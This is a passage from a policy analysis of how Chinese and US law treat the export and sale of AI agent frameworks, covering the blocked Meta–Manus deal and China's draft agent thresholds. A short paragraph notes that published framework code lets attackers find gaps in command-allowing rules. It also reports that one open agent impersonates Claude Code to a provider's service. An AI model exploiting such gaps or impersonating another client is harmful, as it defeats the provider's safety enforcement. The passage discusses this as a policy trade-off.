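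Leaked code is harder to classify. Thousands of people could download Claude Code's source, but Anthropic hadn't agreed to that and was demanding that they take down their copies. Its copyright notices look like a restriction on sharing the code, so the original may not count as published. Claw Code, a rewrite that its developers openly offer to everyone, is more likely to count. If it does, a cautious foreign company could lawfully use it instead of the original and learn much the same design.

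The exclusion applies only to what the owner has published. OpenAI's release of Codex doesn't exempt the settings it keeps on its servers, and an engineer who privately teaches a foreign client how to adapt the code may reveal unpublished technology. If frameworks were on the control list, that teaching could need a licence even though the code did not.

### Publishing a framework as a choice

Neither a published framework nor published weights can be recalled, but a developer gives up more control by publishing weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or close an account. A user who downloads a framework still needs a model. If that model is hosted, its supplier can still do both, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. The danger of an open framework therefore depends on the open weights that people can run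 in it, and grows as those weights improve.

Releasing another open coding agent adds almost no risk, because similar ones are already available. A specialised system that turns software flaws into working attacks could add much more risk, and its developer has a good reason not to publish it.

Publishing a framework also helps people attack it, because they can read how it decides which commands to allow and look for gaps. It also shows how the framework identifies itself, which other programs can imitate. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi, an open-source agent, presents itself to Anthropic's service as Claude Code so that its users can use their Claude subscriptions. A supplier that relies on its own framework to enforce safety rules therefore can't assume that every request comes from that framework.

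Outsiders can also find and repair those gaps, and safety features spread like other features. Between April and July, Codex gained a model that reviews risky commands before they run, a feature Claude Code already had. The planning modes that spread to all four model companies' agents are partly a safety feature, because they stop an agent from changing files before the user has seen its plan. The US government accepted this trade-off when it had the AI Cyber Challenge teams publish their systems for finding security flaws.

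Openness can also bring influence. OpenCode reads skills written for Claude Code, and OpenHands accepts Claude Code plugins, so Anthropic's formats are becoming common even among competitors. This helps American officials if they want foreign developers to depend on American conventions. But this dependence is weak, because Alibaba can keep improving its copy of Gemini CLI whatever Google does.

On balance, the case for leaving general coding frameworks open is strong. It is weaker for attack systems that are much more capable than the best free alternative. For those systems, the developer's decision whether to publish matters more than any later export licence.

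### What a licence could still delay

A licence can be useful even if it only delays rivals in getting a framework. For a general coding agent, however, the delay is probably a few months at most, since features spread within weeks. The 30-day agency review alone could use up much of a framework's lead.

An unpublished system with few equivalents, such as a military planning system or software that keeps thousands of agents working on one problem, is easier to keep from rivals. It can run entirely on its owner's servers, which makes a packaging mistake like Anthropic's unlikely. Few outsiders know how it works, and a rival may need a long time to rebuild it. A licence requirement would then stop the owner from selling the system to a foreign buyer and saving the buyer that time.

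Selling the whole team could transfer even more than selling the code, because the buyer would get the engineers, their private tests and their knowledge of what had failed. Suppose a rival needs eighteen months to build an equivalent alone and two months with the original team. Blocking the purchase would then delay the rival by sixteen months, or less if a leak, a published equivalent or a new model ended the lead sooner. If the framework is a thin layer over a hosted model, the rival may need only two months with or without the team, and blocking the purchase would not delay it.

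A list entry that covered know-how could require a licence before American engineers explained an unpublished design to a foreign buyer's staff. It couldn't stop those engineers from leaving their jobs and taking their general skill with them. Under the deemed-export rule, it would also affect foreign engineers at American companies. Chinese law goes further, because it can treat the purchase of a company as a technology export.

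## The Manus case in Chinese and American law

Manus is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a foreign buyer from acquiring an agent framework and the people who built it. In April 2026, China ordered Meta to give up the company, four months after Meta announced the purchase. A year earlier, the US Treasury had asked whether an American investment in Manus fell under rules restricting US investment in sensitive Chinese AI. Neither government had a rule on agent frameworks, so officials had to apply laws written for other purposes.

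### From launch to sale

The company behind Manus, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing. Its Beijing firm dates to April 2022 and a sister company in Singapore to about 2023, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. Engineers at the Beijing firm developed the early version of Manus, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28 per cent of that firm in early 2025.

Butterfly Effect released Manus on 6 March 2025, by invitation only. According to a Chinese-language analysis on Mondaq, the website had more than ten million visits in four hours, and resellers asked 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $14,000) for an invitation code. The agent ran on models from Anthropic and other companies. According to Mint, it broke an assignment into parts and used each model for what it did best. The company's own assets were therefore mostly a framework, a skilled team and a fast-growing group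 of users. Observers argued over whether Manus was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of other firms' products. According to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, they never settled the question, because the company hadn't disclosed enough and there was no agreed way to test the claim.

In April 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, at a reported valuation of about $500 million, and one of Benchmark's partners joined the board. That summer the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. The company said it moved because its customers were outside China and many of the models it used weren't available there. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annualised revenue above $100 million.

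Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. It declined to give the price. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, put it at more than $2 billion, other reports at $2.5 billion, and some estimates at $3 billion or more. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

### The review and the order

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess Meta's acquisition of Manus. Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) reports that the ministry would check whether the deal complied with rules on export control, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for an article in Mint said officials looked first at the agent technology. According to the same article, Beijing had few tools to block a deal between an American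 company and one based in Singapore.

Beijing had some leverage over the founders. According to The Straits Times' *Can China really block Meta's Manus AI acquisition?* (2026), officials summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Yichao Ji, for questioning and barred them from leaving the country. Chambers is more cautious, noting that the Wall Street Journal described official advice not to travel rather than a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was unaware of the matter.

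The order came on 27 April from a different body, an office within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. In a single sentence, the office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal, according to the English version of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The statement didn't name Meta or give reasons. Meta replied that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

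Meta nevertheless gave the company up. The two businesses separated their operations in May and stopped sharing data. The founders and the earlier investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund then bought the shares back from Meta at the $2 billion valuation Meta had paid, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026), dated 11 August, that it would soon be independent again. It resumed independent operations on 1 September. By October it had raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, as UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* reports.

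### Why Beijing used investment review

The commerce ministry had started with export control, and Geopolitechs notes that many lawyers and policy watchers expected the case to end there. Beijing instead used its security review of foreign investment, which it had never publicly used before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*.

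Export controls would have been hard to apply to Manus. China's technology catalogue had an entry for speech technology and AI interfaces, but it covered only those designed specifically for Chinese or for China's minority languages. Chambers concludes that public information isn't enough to determine whether anything in Manus fell under that entry. An export-control case also needs a transfer out of China, and the most obvious one was the staff's move to Singapore, months before Meta became involved. When the United States pressed ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in 2020, China could gain a veto over the sale by adding recommendation algorithms to its control list, because ByteDance's engineers and code were still in the country. If China had added agent technology to the list in January 2026, the Manus team would already have left.

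A deal can face investment review in China even if it involves no listed technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou 2026), by Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes the procedure. Outside the defence sector, a foreign investor must file for review if the target works in a field important to national security and the investor will gain actual control. The fields include "important information technology and internet products and services" and "key technologies". Control can mean owning more than half the shares, or owning fewer but materially influencing the target's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They can approve the deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it.

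Article 12 of the review rules requires an investor that has already completed a prohibited deal to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. This made the procedure suitable for a sale that had already closed. The parties also couldn't appeal, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final.

### Looking past the place of registration

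The law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" within China. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so officials could apply the law only by treating Manus as Chinese.

Chinese state newspapers defended this as "substance over form". Mondaq quotes Economic Daily as saying that Chinese law governs a cross-border deal if the core technology, data and talent came from China, wherever the company is registered. People's Daily added that companies can't escape their obligations by changing their registration, rearranging their shares or moving their research abroad.

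Chambers offers a more detailed reconstruction, written from the viewpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer, that relies on the word "project" in the order. Because the order prohibited the purchase of a project rather than a company's shares, officials could treat the Beijing research, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous sequence. On this reading, the early work in Beijing gave China its territorial connection, and the sale to Meta only prompted officials to act. The analysis describes this as an inference, since the order doesn't identify the assets or companies that made up the project, or the legal step that linked them to investment in China.

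This leaves the doctrine without a clear limit. Manus was an easy case because a Beijing firm had built the first version and the whole founding team had come from there. The published order gives no guidance on a company with one Chinese founder, or one whose engineers left China before writing any code.

American officials have also looked past a company's formal structure. In 2020 they ordered ByteDance, whose parent is a Cayman Islands company, to divest TikTok's American business, three years after ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly. But Musical.ly was plainly an American business with American users, and when Congress later passed a law to force a sale, ByteDance could challenge it up to the Supreme Court.

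A legal claim over a Singaporean company would have had little effect if China couldn't enforce it. The two founders were reportedly in China and unable to leave, though Realtid's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* reports that they later appeared at a product launch in Singapore. The Chinese company Tencent had invested in Manus before the sale and could help buy it back. These facts probably mattered at least as much as the legal doctrine. China would find it much harder to enforce a claim against a team that stayed abroad and had only foreign investors.

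### The outbound-investment rules of July 2026

Eight days after the Manus order, China's premier signed new regulations on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. They cover an earlier stage of the same route, when a Chinese team moves its technology abroad. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the main articles. Article 2 applies the rules to individuals living in China as well as companies, so a founder who sets up an offshore company is now covered.

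Article 13 bars investors from moving prohibited technology abroad, or restricted technology without permission. It covers transfers made by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across the border or training people in another country. If the rules had been in force in 2025 and the catalogue had listed the Manus framework, moving the engineers to Singapore could have required a licence even if they had taken no files.

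Article 13 depends on the catalogue, so it wouldn't have applied to an unlisted framework. Article 15, which doesn't depend on the catalogue, provides for security review of any outbound investment that may affect national security, and of later transfers of the assets involved. China's October 2026 draft catalogue would narrow the gap in Article 13 by listing agent technology, and its ownership trigger would cover a deal like Meta's.

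An executive responsible for a prohibited investment who refuses to undo it faces a fine of only 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, while the company can be fined 5 to 10 per cent of the investment. A travel rule in force since 15 September 2026 is probably a stronger deterrent to individuals. It lets officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

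Mondaq advises companies to work out whether a foreign customer receives only the results of a service or a system it could run independently. For an agent, the parts to check include the system prompt, the knowledge base, and the logic that calls tools and carries out tasks. Offering a hosted agent that keeps all of these on the supplier's servers would be safer by this test than selling the whole company.

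### The US Treasury and Benchmark's stake

Since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and required investors to report others. In May 2025, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the department had asked Benchmark whether these rules covered its stake in Manus, or why they didn't.

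US Treasury's *§ 850.202* (2024) defines an AI system in two parts. The first covers a machine-based system that takes in data, builds a model from it and uses the model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The second, which Manus plainly met, covers any software, tool or application that runs wholly or partly on such a system.

Even when the definition is met, an investment is covered only if the company receiving the money is sufficiently Chinese and develops a listed kind of AI system. Some kinds are listed by purpose, such as military use, mass surveillance or penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses). Others are listed because they were trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

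Benchmark's lawyers argued that Manus didn't develop AI in this sense. They called it a "wrapper", a product built around models that other companies had trained. The official explanation of the rule supports this argument well. Several firms had objected during the drafting that the second part of the definition would cover everyone who builds on somebody else's AI. US Treasury (2024) kept the wording but explained that such a company is covered only if it develops the system by, for example, designing or substantively modifying the underlying model. Removing a model's safeguards would count, but apparently writing a better loop around an unchanged model would not.

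Manus reportedly fine-tuned some of its models, meaning that it trained them further for its own purposes, which weakens the argument that it was not developing an AI system. The Treasury exempts fine-tuning for a company's internal, non-commercial use, but Manus sold subscriptions. If its fine-tuning was a substantive modification, Manus was developing an AI system. The computing threshold could then matter, because the Treasury adds up the computing power used to train every model from which a system derives. Even a small amount of fine-tuning might therefore make the original model's whole training run count toward the threshold, although years of work on the framework would not count.

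Semafor also reports a broader objection, that investing in a company that finds better ways to run models could help China even if the company never trains one. Ji had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and much recent progress in AI has come from running models in better ways, without more training. This is a reason to change the rule, but it doesn't show that the existing rule covered Manus, since a framework with no listed purpose has no training computation of its own to measure.

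The lawyers also argued that Manus wasn't really Chinese. Its parent was a Cayman Islands company, its employees worked in four countries, and its data was on Western companies' servers outside China. Congress has since made that kind of argument harder to make with the COINS Act, passed as part of the defence bill in December 2025, which extends the rule to companies "subject to the direction or control" of those already covered, according to Covington (2025). The Act also provides for advisory opinions, which a firm in Benchmark's position could request before investing. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* explains that the Treasury has until about March 2027 to write the new regulations and that the existing ones apply until then. The wider definition of a Chinese company doesn't address the wrapper argument.

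Benchmark has since left the company with several times what it invested, and Tencent has acquired Benchmark's original stake, according to The Business Times.

### Framework, team, data or precedent

The NDRC gave no reasons, so Beijing's motive has to be inferred from officials' actions and from what people told reporters. The first evidence that the framework motivated Beijing is the review's early focus on agent technology. According to Zhou, the company's core value lies in its algorithms, system architecture and ability to coordinate several models, all developed largely in China.

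People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that the technology didn't seem as strategically important as semiconductors, batteries or rare earths, and that others could eventually match it. The quick appearance of OpenManus, a free imitation, supported this view. By September 2026, according to The Business Times, general products such as Moonshot's Kimi and Anthropic's Claude could increasingly handle desktop tasks as well as Manus did. If Beijing wanted to keep the code, it acted late and recovered little, because Meta had owned the framework for more than four months before the businesses separated and its engineers kept what they had learned.

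The team is a better candidate. Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025) quotes a post in which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, welcomed the Manus staff as "world class" at finding unused capability in existing models and building agents to exploit it. Keeping those employees was a large part of the deal. The $2 billion price is about $19 million per employee, though this doesn't measure their skill, because Meta was also buying a business with rapidly growing revenue. After the separation, the same team released Manus 2.0, built on a new task-execution system called Cascade, so a buyer with only the December 2025 code would already have been a version behind.

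But if Beijing's main aim was to get the engineers back, the order only partly succeeded. The company is still headquartered in Singapore, although it has begun hiring teams to develop products for the Chinese market.

Data seems less important. Manus deleted some users' data to satisfy regulators, but only data created on or after 29 December 2025, the day Meta announced the purchase. The cutoff looks more like part of reversing the sale than an attempt to protect Chinese personal information. Older records, from the months when the company still operated in China, were more likely to concern Chinese users.

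Most of what officials did fits a wish to set a precedent. They made no public move when Manus left for Singapore, and acted only when an American company bought it. The Wall Street Journal's sources said officials feared that other start-ups would copy the route of moving abroad and then selling to an American buyer. During the buyback, regulators refused to let in new investors because they wanted a strict return to the original state. That strictness did little to protect code Meta had already seen, but it made the reversal of the sale unmistakable. (The result wasn't quite the original state, since the stake Benchmark had once owned went to Tencent.)

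The punishment was mild for everyone except Meta. Benchmark made a large profit, and the founders got their company back and were soon raising money at a reported valuation of $4 billion. Other founders will have learned that a sale to a large American company may be reversed, and perhaps also that Chinese investors will pay well for a company that stays.

Blocking the Manus sale could be worthwhile as a precedent even if Manus had little that others couldn't copy, because the next company to try the same route might have more. The case is therefore weak evidence that agent frameworks are strategic, but better evidence that a government can stop the sale of a framework company without listing frameworks for export control. Premise 6, that no other instrument does the job better, thus seems doubtful for whole-company sales. But investment review depends on a change of control. If Butterfly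 Effect had stayed in Beijing and licensed its private code to Meta without any shares changing hands, officials would have had no acquisition to prohibit. A catalogue entry for agent technology would have given them a power they lacked.

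## China's draft export controls on agent technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry and science and technology ministry asked for comments on a plan to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue (Announcement No. 48). Agents have their own entries in the draft, separate from those for large models, chips, computing clusters and information processing. A company could therefore need a licence to export an agent framework even if it exported no controlled model with it.

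The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licences for the other 26. Six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements cover AI, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The whole catalogue had 24 banned and 110 restricted technologies before an update in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, so the draft would lengthen the list of bans by more than half. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the catalogue, describes it as one of China's three main export-control lists. The other two cover dual-use items, and Announcement No. 48 doesn't change them.

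### What is already in force

The comment period ended on 15 November. The announcement was still a consultation draft on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), so the proposed bans and licence requirements did not yet apply.

A registration duty does apply. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It includes exports that a company had begun but not finished by that date. A company must register when:

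1. it transfers ownership of the technology to a foreign party, for example by selling the intellectual property;
2. it licenses technology located in China for use abroad;
3. a foreign party becomes the owner or "actual controller" of technology located in China;
4. the ministry announces some other situation that requires it.

Registration is a filing, not an approval, as National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains. In theory, a company could register an agent that the draft would ban and then export it, unless another law prevented it. Companies also decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

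The draft comes with an interim registration system, which no earlier revision of the catalogue had, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. Exporters would enter the recipient, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade on a form. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects means open-source releases and code that a company shares with its own foreign offices.

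### The agent thresholds

In guidelines issued in May 2026, China's State Council defined agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Nearly every product in this field fits this definition. The October draft is narrower because it sets numerical thresholds, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that a product isn't restricted just because it is an agent.

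The most detailed account of the thresholds comes from 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews. Three kinds of agent technology appear under entry 266505X, and meeting the conditions for any one of them would make a technology restricted:

| Technology | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in splitting the task and 90% success on subtasks |
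| Multi-agent collaboration | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice a single agent's completion time, and at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, and 90% success when combining three or more |

Two law firms' summaries agree with this account where they overlap. Akin lists planning, multi-agent collaboration, tool use and game-theoretic decisions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal write that the draft's criteria include the depth, accuracy and success rate of an agent's work. They also mention the ability to operate computer systems, for which 荣 gives no figure, so the official text may contain a further condition.

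Some of the thresholds are easier to meet than they look. An agent could meet the planning threshold and still usually fail to finish a long job. If each of 20 subtasks succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Read literally, the time limit for multi-agent work lets a team of 60 agents take up to twice as long as one agent would, so the team needn't save any time. The figures also depend on the model inside the agent, so it is doubtful that they measure anything stable about a framework.

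A separate test covers agents that make game-theoretic decisions, meaning decisions that have to take an opponent's responses into account. An agent is restricted under this test only if it meets three conditions together:

- it plans at least 20 steps deep or runs at least 10 agents at once;
- it reacts to a complex, changing situation within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units;
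- it beats more than 90 per cent of people on a standard game benchmark.

A coding agent would probably be too slow to meet the test, because it waits for a large model's output before each action. 荣 connects the test with military technology but notes that game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase may also meet it. Those companies could still sell their games abroad, but might need a licence to export the decision-making software behind them.

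The draft would also ban exports of some agents outright. According to National Law Review, the ban would cover agents that meet the thresholds for restricted agents and that their developers intend specifically or primarily for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A general coding agent used by a ministry would presumably be restricted but not banned. An army's planning agent that handles chains of only 15 steps, 20 helper agents and 50 tools would escape the ban because it doesn't meet the thresholds, however much it revealed about the army. China's secrecy laws might well stop that export anyway.

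### How the model thresholds differ

The draft would apply to a large model if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the global top ten at the time of export. It would restrict the model's weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and use.

A developer knows the first two figures from its own records. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. The top-ten condition is much looser because it can refer to overall performance, a specialised ability, number of calls, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

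The agent thresholds fall between the two. They are numerical, but a company can measure its own agent against them only by running tests, and the results will depend on the tasks it chooses.

The separate entries matter most for companies without a large model of their own. A start-up that builds on other companies' models, as Manus did, has no training run or parameter count to check, but its agent could still meet the test for tool use. 荣 thinks the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu might also be restricted if those companies transferred the technology abroad or installed it there.

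### Published code and the automatic licence

The public-domain exemption applies to every AI entry in the draft, including the bans. It covers technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. A first release isn't covered, as National Law Review points out, because the technology is still private when the company decides to publish it. The same should be true of new features a company adds to a published framework.

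The ministry proposes to grant automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted technology. Its spokesperson described the procedure as "即报即出", roughly "report and export at once". But Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no procedure yet for automatic licences in technology exports. It has used automatic licences for imports of goods since 2004, and the usual wait is ten working days.

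A wait of ten working days would be a bigger problem for agent software than for a new model, because agent software is updated more often. Claude Code's version number rose by 118 between the end of March and July 2026. A Chinese framework updated at that pace would go through about a dozen versions while waiting for one licence. Most updates probably wouldn't add restricted technology, but someone would have to check each one. If filing is enough to proceed, as the spokesperson suggested, there would be paperwork but no delay.

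An ordinary licence takes much longer. The company first applies to its local commerce bureau, which has 30 working days to decide, together with local science officials, whether to issue a letter of intent. The company may negotiate in substance and sign a contract only after it receives the letter. It then applies for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more working days, and the contract has no effect until the licence arrives. The two reviews can take nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiations. Features of coding agents spread within weeks, so a general framework could lose much of its lead before the sale is complete.

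Companies have a reason to publish code before the final catalogue takes effect, because the catalogue will not cover code that is already public. ChinaTalk described this incentive for large models, and it is probably stronger for frameworks, which cost less to develop and are already mostly open. It is strongest for agents in the banned class, because National Law Review notes that banned technology gets no automatic licence, so a company could not lawfully publish it once the rules are final.

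### Whether the service exemption covers agents

The commerce ministry addressed hosted services in a Q&A published with the draft, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) carries in full. The basic test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a restricted large model to provide an app, a website, online software, an API (a connection through which other programs call the model) or a lightweight version on the user's device does not count as exporting large-model technology.

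Under the draft, installing restricted technology abroad counts as an export, even on servers the company owns and runs. The location of the software therefore matters more than what the customer can see. A customer in Jakarta might notice no difference between an agent that runs in Shanghai and one that runs in Singapore, but the second requires the supplier to move the framework out of China. The ministry would offer an automatic licence for lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud.

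The draft controls overseas deployment of restricted AI technology in general, but its exemption for services refers only to large models. On a strict reading, a company that hosts a restricted agent in China and sells access abroad is exempt for the model but not for the framework.

The more generous reading is probably right. The basic test supports it, since no agent technology leaves China when a foreign customer sends a task and gets a result. The ministry's answer also begins by referring to AI models and "application products" together, and companies usually sell agents as apps and online software. Still, Mondaq warned in 2025 that even remote calls to an algorithm might count as technology exports under China's general rules, which don't define the term precisely. A company with a large foreign business would want the final catalogue to mention agents by name.

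Agents that run on the customer's own computer are a harder problem because the customer receives a copy of the framework. The exemption for lightweight versions concerns models, and the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight". The ministry also said that the controls don't extend to products made with the listed technologies, so a company might argue that a compiled agent is a product rather than technology. That argument is weak because an installed agent contains its loop and orchestration code, even if people can hardly read them, whereas a solar panel doesn't contain the process that made it. The argument is weaker still if the supplier delivers readable source code.

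### Four ways to take a framework abroad

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has developed a private framework that meets the threshold for tool use and isn't intended for sensitive users. It runs on a model that falls below all the model thresholds. The company can publish the framework, sell itself to a foreign buyer, license the code to a foreign customer or offer a hosted agent. Its duties would differ roughly as follows:

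| The company's plan | Registration now | Licence if China adopts the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the code | Probably | Automatic |
| Sell itself to a foreign buyer | Yes | Probably an ordinary licence |
| License the private code abroad | Yes | Ordinary licence |
| Host the agent in China for foreign users | Probably not | Probably none |

If the company publishes the code under an open-source licence, it permits anyone to use the code, including people abroad. That fits the second registration trigger, and the form's question about exports without a contract suggests that officials had such releases in mind. Publication would then get easier treatment than a licence to one customer, which is strange because publication gives the code to that customer and everyone else.

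Officials can't recall published code, but they could stop a first release. The automatic licence is therefore best explained as support for Chinese open-source development, which the ministry says it wants to encourage.

A sale of the company falls under the third registration trigger. ChinaTalk writes that this trigger effectively codifies the Manus case, and that a similar deal would need an export licence in future. That goes a little beyond the announcement, which lists changes of control only as a reason to register. The general rules define technology export to include transfers through investment, but Mondaq found that local commerce offices disagreed about share purchases. Some thought a change of shareholders could count as an export, while others thought it didn't if the company still owned the technology. If the ministry keeps the third trigger in its final rules, it will have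 adopted the first view.

The trigger also covers only technology located in China. If the Hangzhou company moved its code and engineers to Singapore before the sale, as Manus did, the move itself would probably be an export. Officials would have to notice the move when it happened, or argue later that the technology was still Chinese.

A minority investment that changes neither the owner nor the actual controller is not a trigger by itself, according to National Law Review. Chinese company law uses "actual controller" for someone who can direct a company's conduct in practice, but the announcement doesn't say whether it adopts that meaning, so it is unclear whether an investor with 20 per cent of the shares and a veto over the research budget would count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that a "foreign" owner might include a foreign-owned company registered in China, in which case a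 sale between two firms in the same city could require registration.

A licence to a foreign customer is the clearest of the four cases. The company keeps its copyright, but the customer can then run the framework independently, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that this is enough for a technology export. The company would need an ordinary export licence and couldn't begin serious negotiations without the letter of intent. The draft would thus cover a kind of deal that investment review can't. It would also apply within a corporate group. Mondaq understands from dealings with officials that a Chinese company exports technology when it supplies that technology to a foreign affiliate.

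A hosted agent avoids most of this as long as the framework stays in China. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that controlled technical documents, model files or permission to use the technology itself may need separate review if the company supplies them along with the service. The same caution would apply if an agent supplier sent engineers to help a foreign bank rebuild the orchestration on its own machines.

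If China adopts the draft, the rules would push Chinese agent companies towards publishing their code or hosting it in China. Foreign users could still get capable Chinese agents either way, but foreign companies would find it harder to buy private code or the team behind it.

### Official reasons and criticism

The commerce ministry presents the revision as routine. Its spokesperson said that the plan targets no particular country and follows international practice, and that most AI technology would remain free to export. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* say the catalogue needs regular updates because China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own. But Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance".

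The ministry also promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. That would be essential for agents, because 60 agents or 200 tools may soon be ordinary. But China has revised the catalogue only four times since issuing it in 2001 (in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025), while the ranking of the leading coding agents has changed within months. Unless China revises the catalogue much more often, the agent entries are likely to cover more and more ordinary products.

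Critics' first complaint is that the rules are vague. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics called the announcement "extremely expansive" in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), though he added that an export control usually isn't a ban. Colville's example is DeepInfer, a tool for running AI models more efficiently that the Chinese company DeepSeek open-sourced four days after the announcement. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft restricts methods for running a leading model faster, and one of the models it supports was the most used on the model marketplace OpenRouter. The release might therefore need a licence, depending on whether officials accept OpenRouter's list as a global ranking.

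The ministry replies that most of the entries have specific technical limits. This is fair for the agent entries, which are more precise than the top-ten condition for models. But DeepInfer shows framework developers that software around a model may fall under the model entries even if it meets none of the agent thresholds.

A second complaint is the burden on open-source developers. Colville expects open releases to continue much as before, because open source is central to the leadership's AI strategy and the ministry seems more interested in monitoring than in blocking. But he also thinks developers used to releasing their work without asking anyone would lose independence. Even a quick filing requires a developer to identify the technology, judge it against the thresholds and accept responsibility for a wrong answer. Tencent can give this work to its lawyers, but a few people maintaining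 a framework in their spare time might keep it below a threshold or not publish it.

The best-supported complaint is that the rules give the state leverage. The trade specialist Wendy Cutler told The National that Beijing was creating a new tool to control how much companies export and to which countries. The ministry has already promised easier treatment for some technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country's relations with China could affect what it receives. China has also disrupted trade before without banning anything. When it put rare earths under export control in April 2025, Colville writes, the harm to foreign buyers came from slow decisions on ordinary licences.

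The entry for recommendation algorithms that China added during the 2020 TikTok dispute suggests how the agent entries might work. Its wording could cover software at many internet companies, according to Mondaq, but few had applied for a licence and had their application accepted for review. Officials decide case by case without publishing the results, and may consider a company's fame and market share as well as its technology. If they treat agents the same way, most developers may hardly notice the new entries until a foreign company tries to buy something that Beijing wants to keep in China.

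## What United States export controls cover

American export controls on AI have covered advanced chips, the weights of the largest closed models and, for 18 days in June 2026, access to two named models. None of these controls listed agent frameworks. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| What the control covers | Status | Effect on an agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | In force since 2022 | Limits how many agents a foreign buyer can run |
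| Large amounts of computing power rented abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 | The same, for rented chips |
| Closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | None |
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026 | Stopped foreign users' frameworks from calling the two models |

The chip controls are the oldest. Since November 2023 they have also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. In January 2026 the government began considering some exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

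### The AI Diffusion rule

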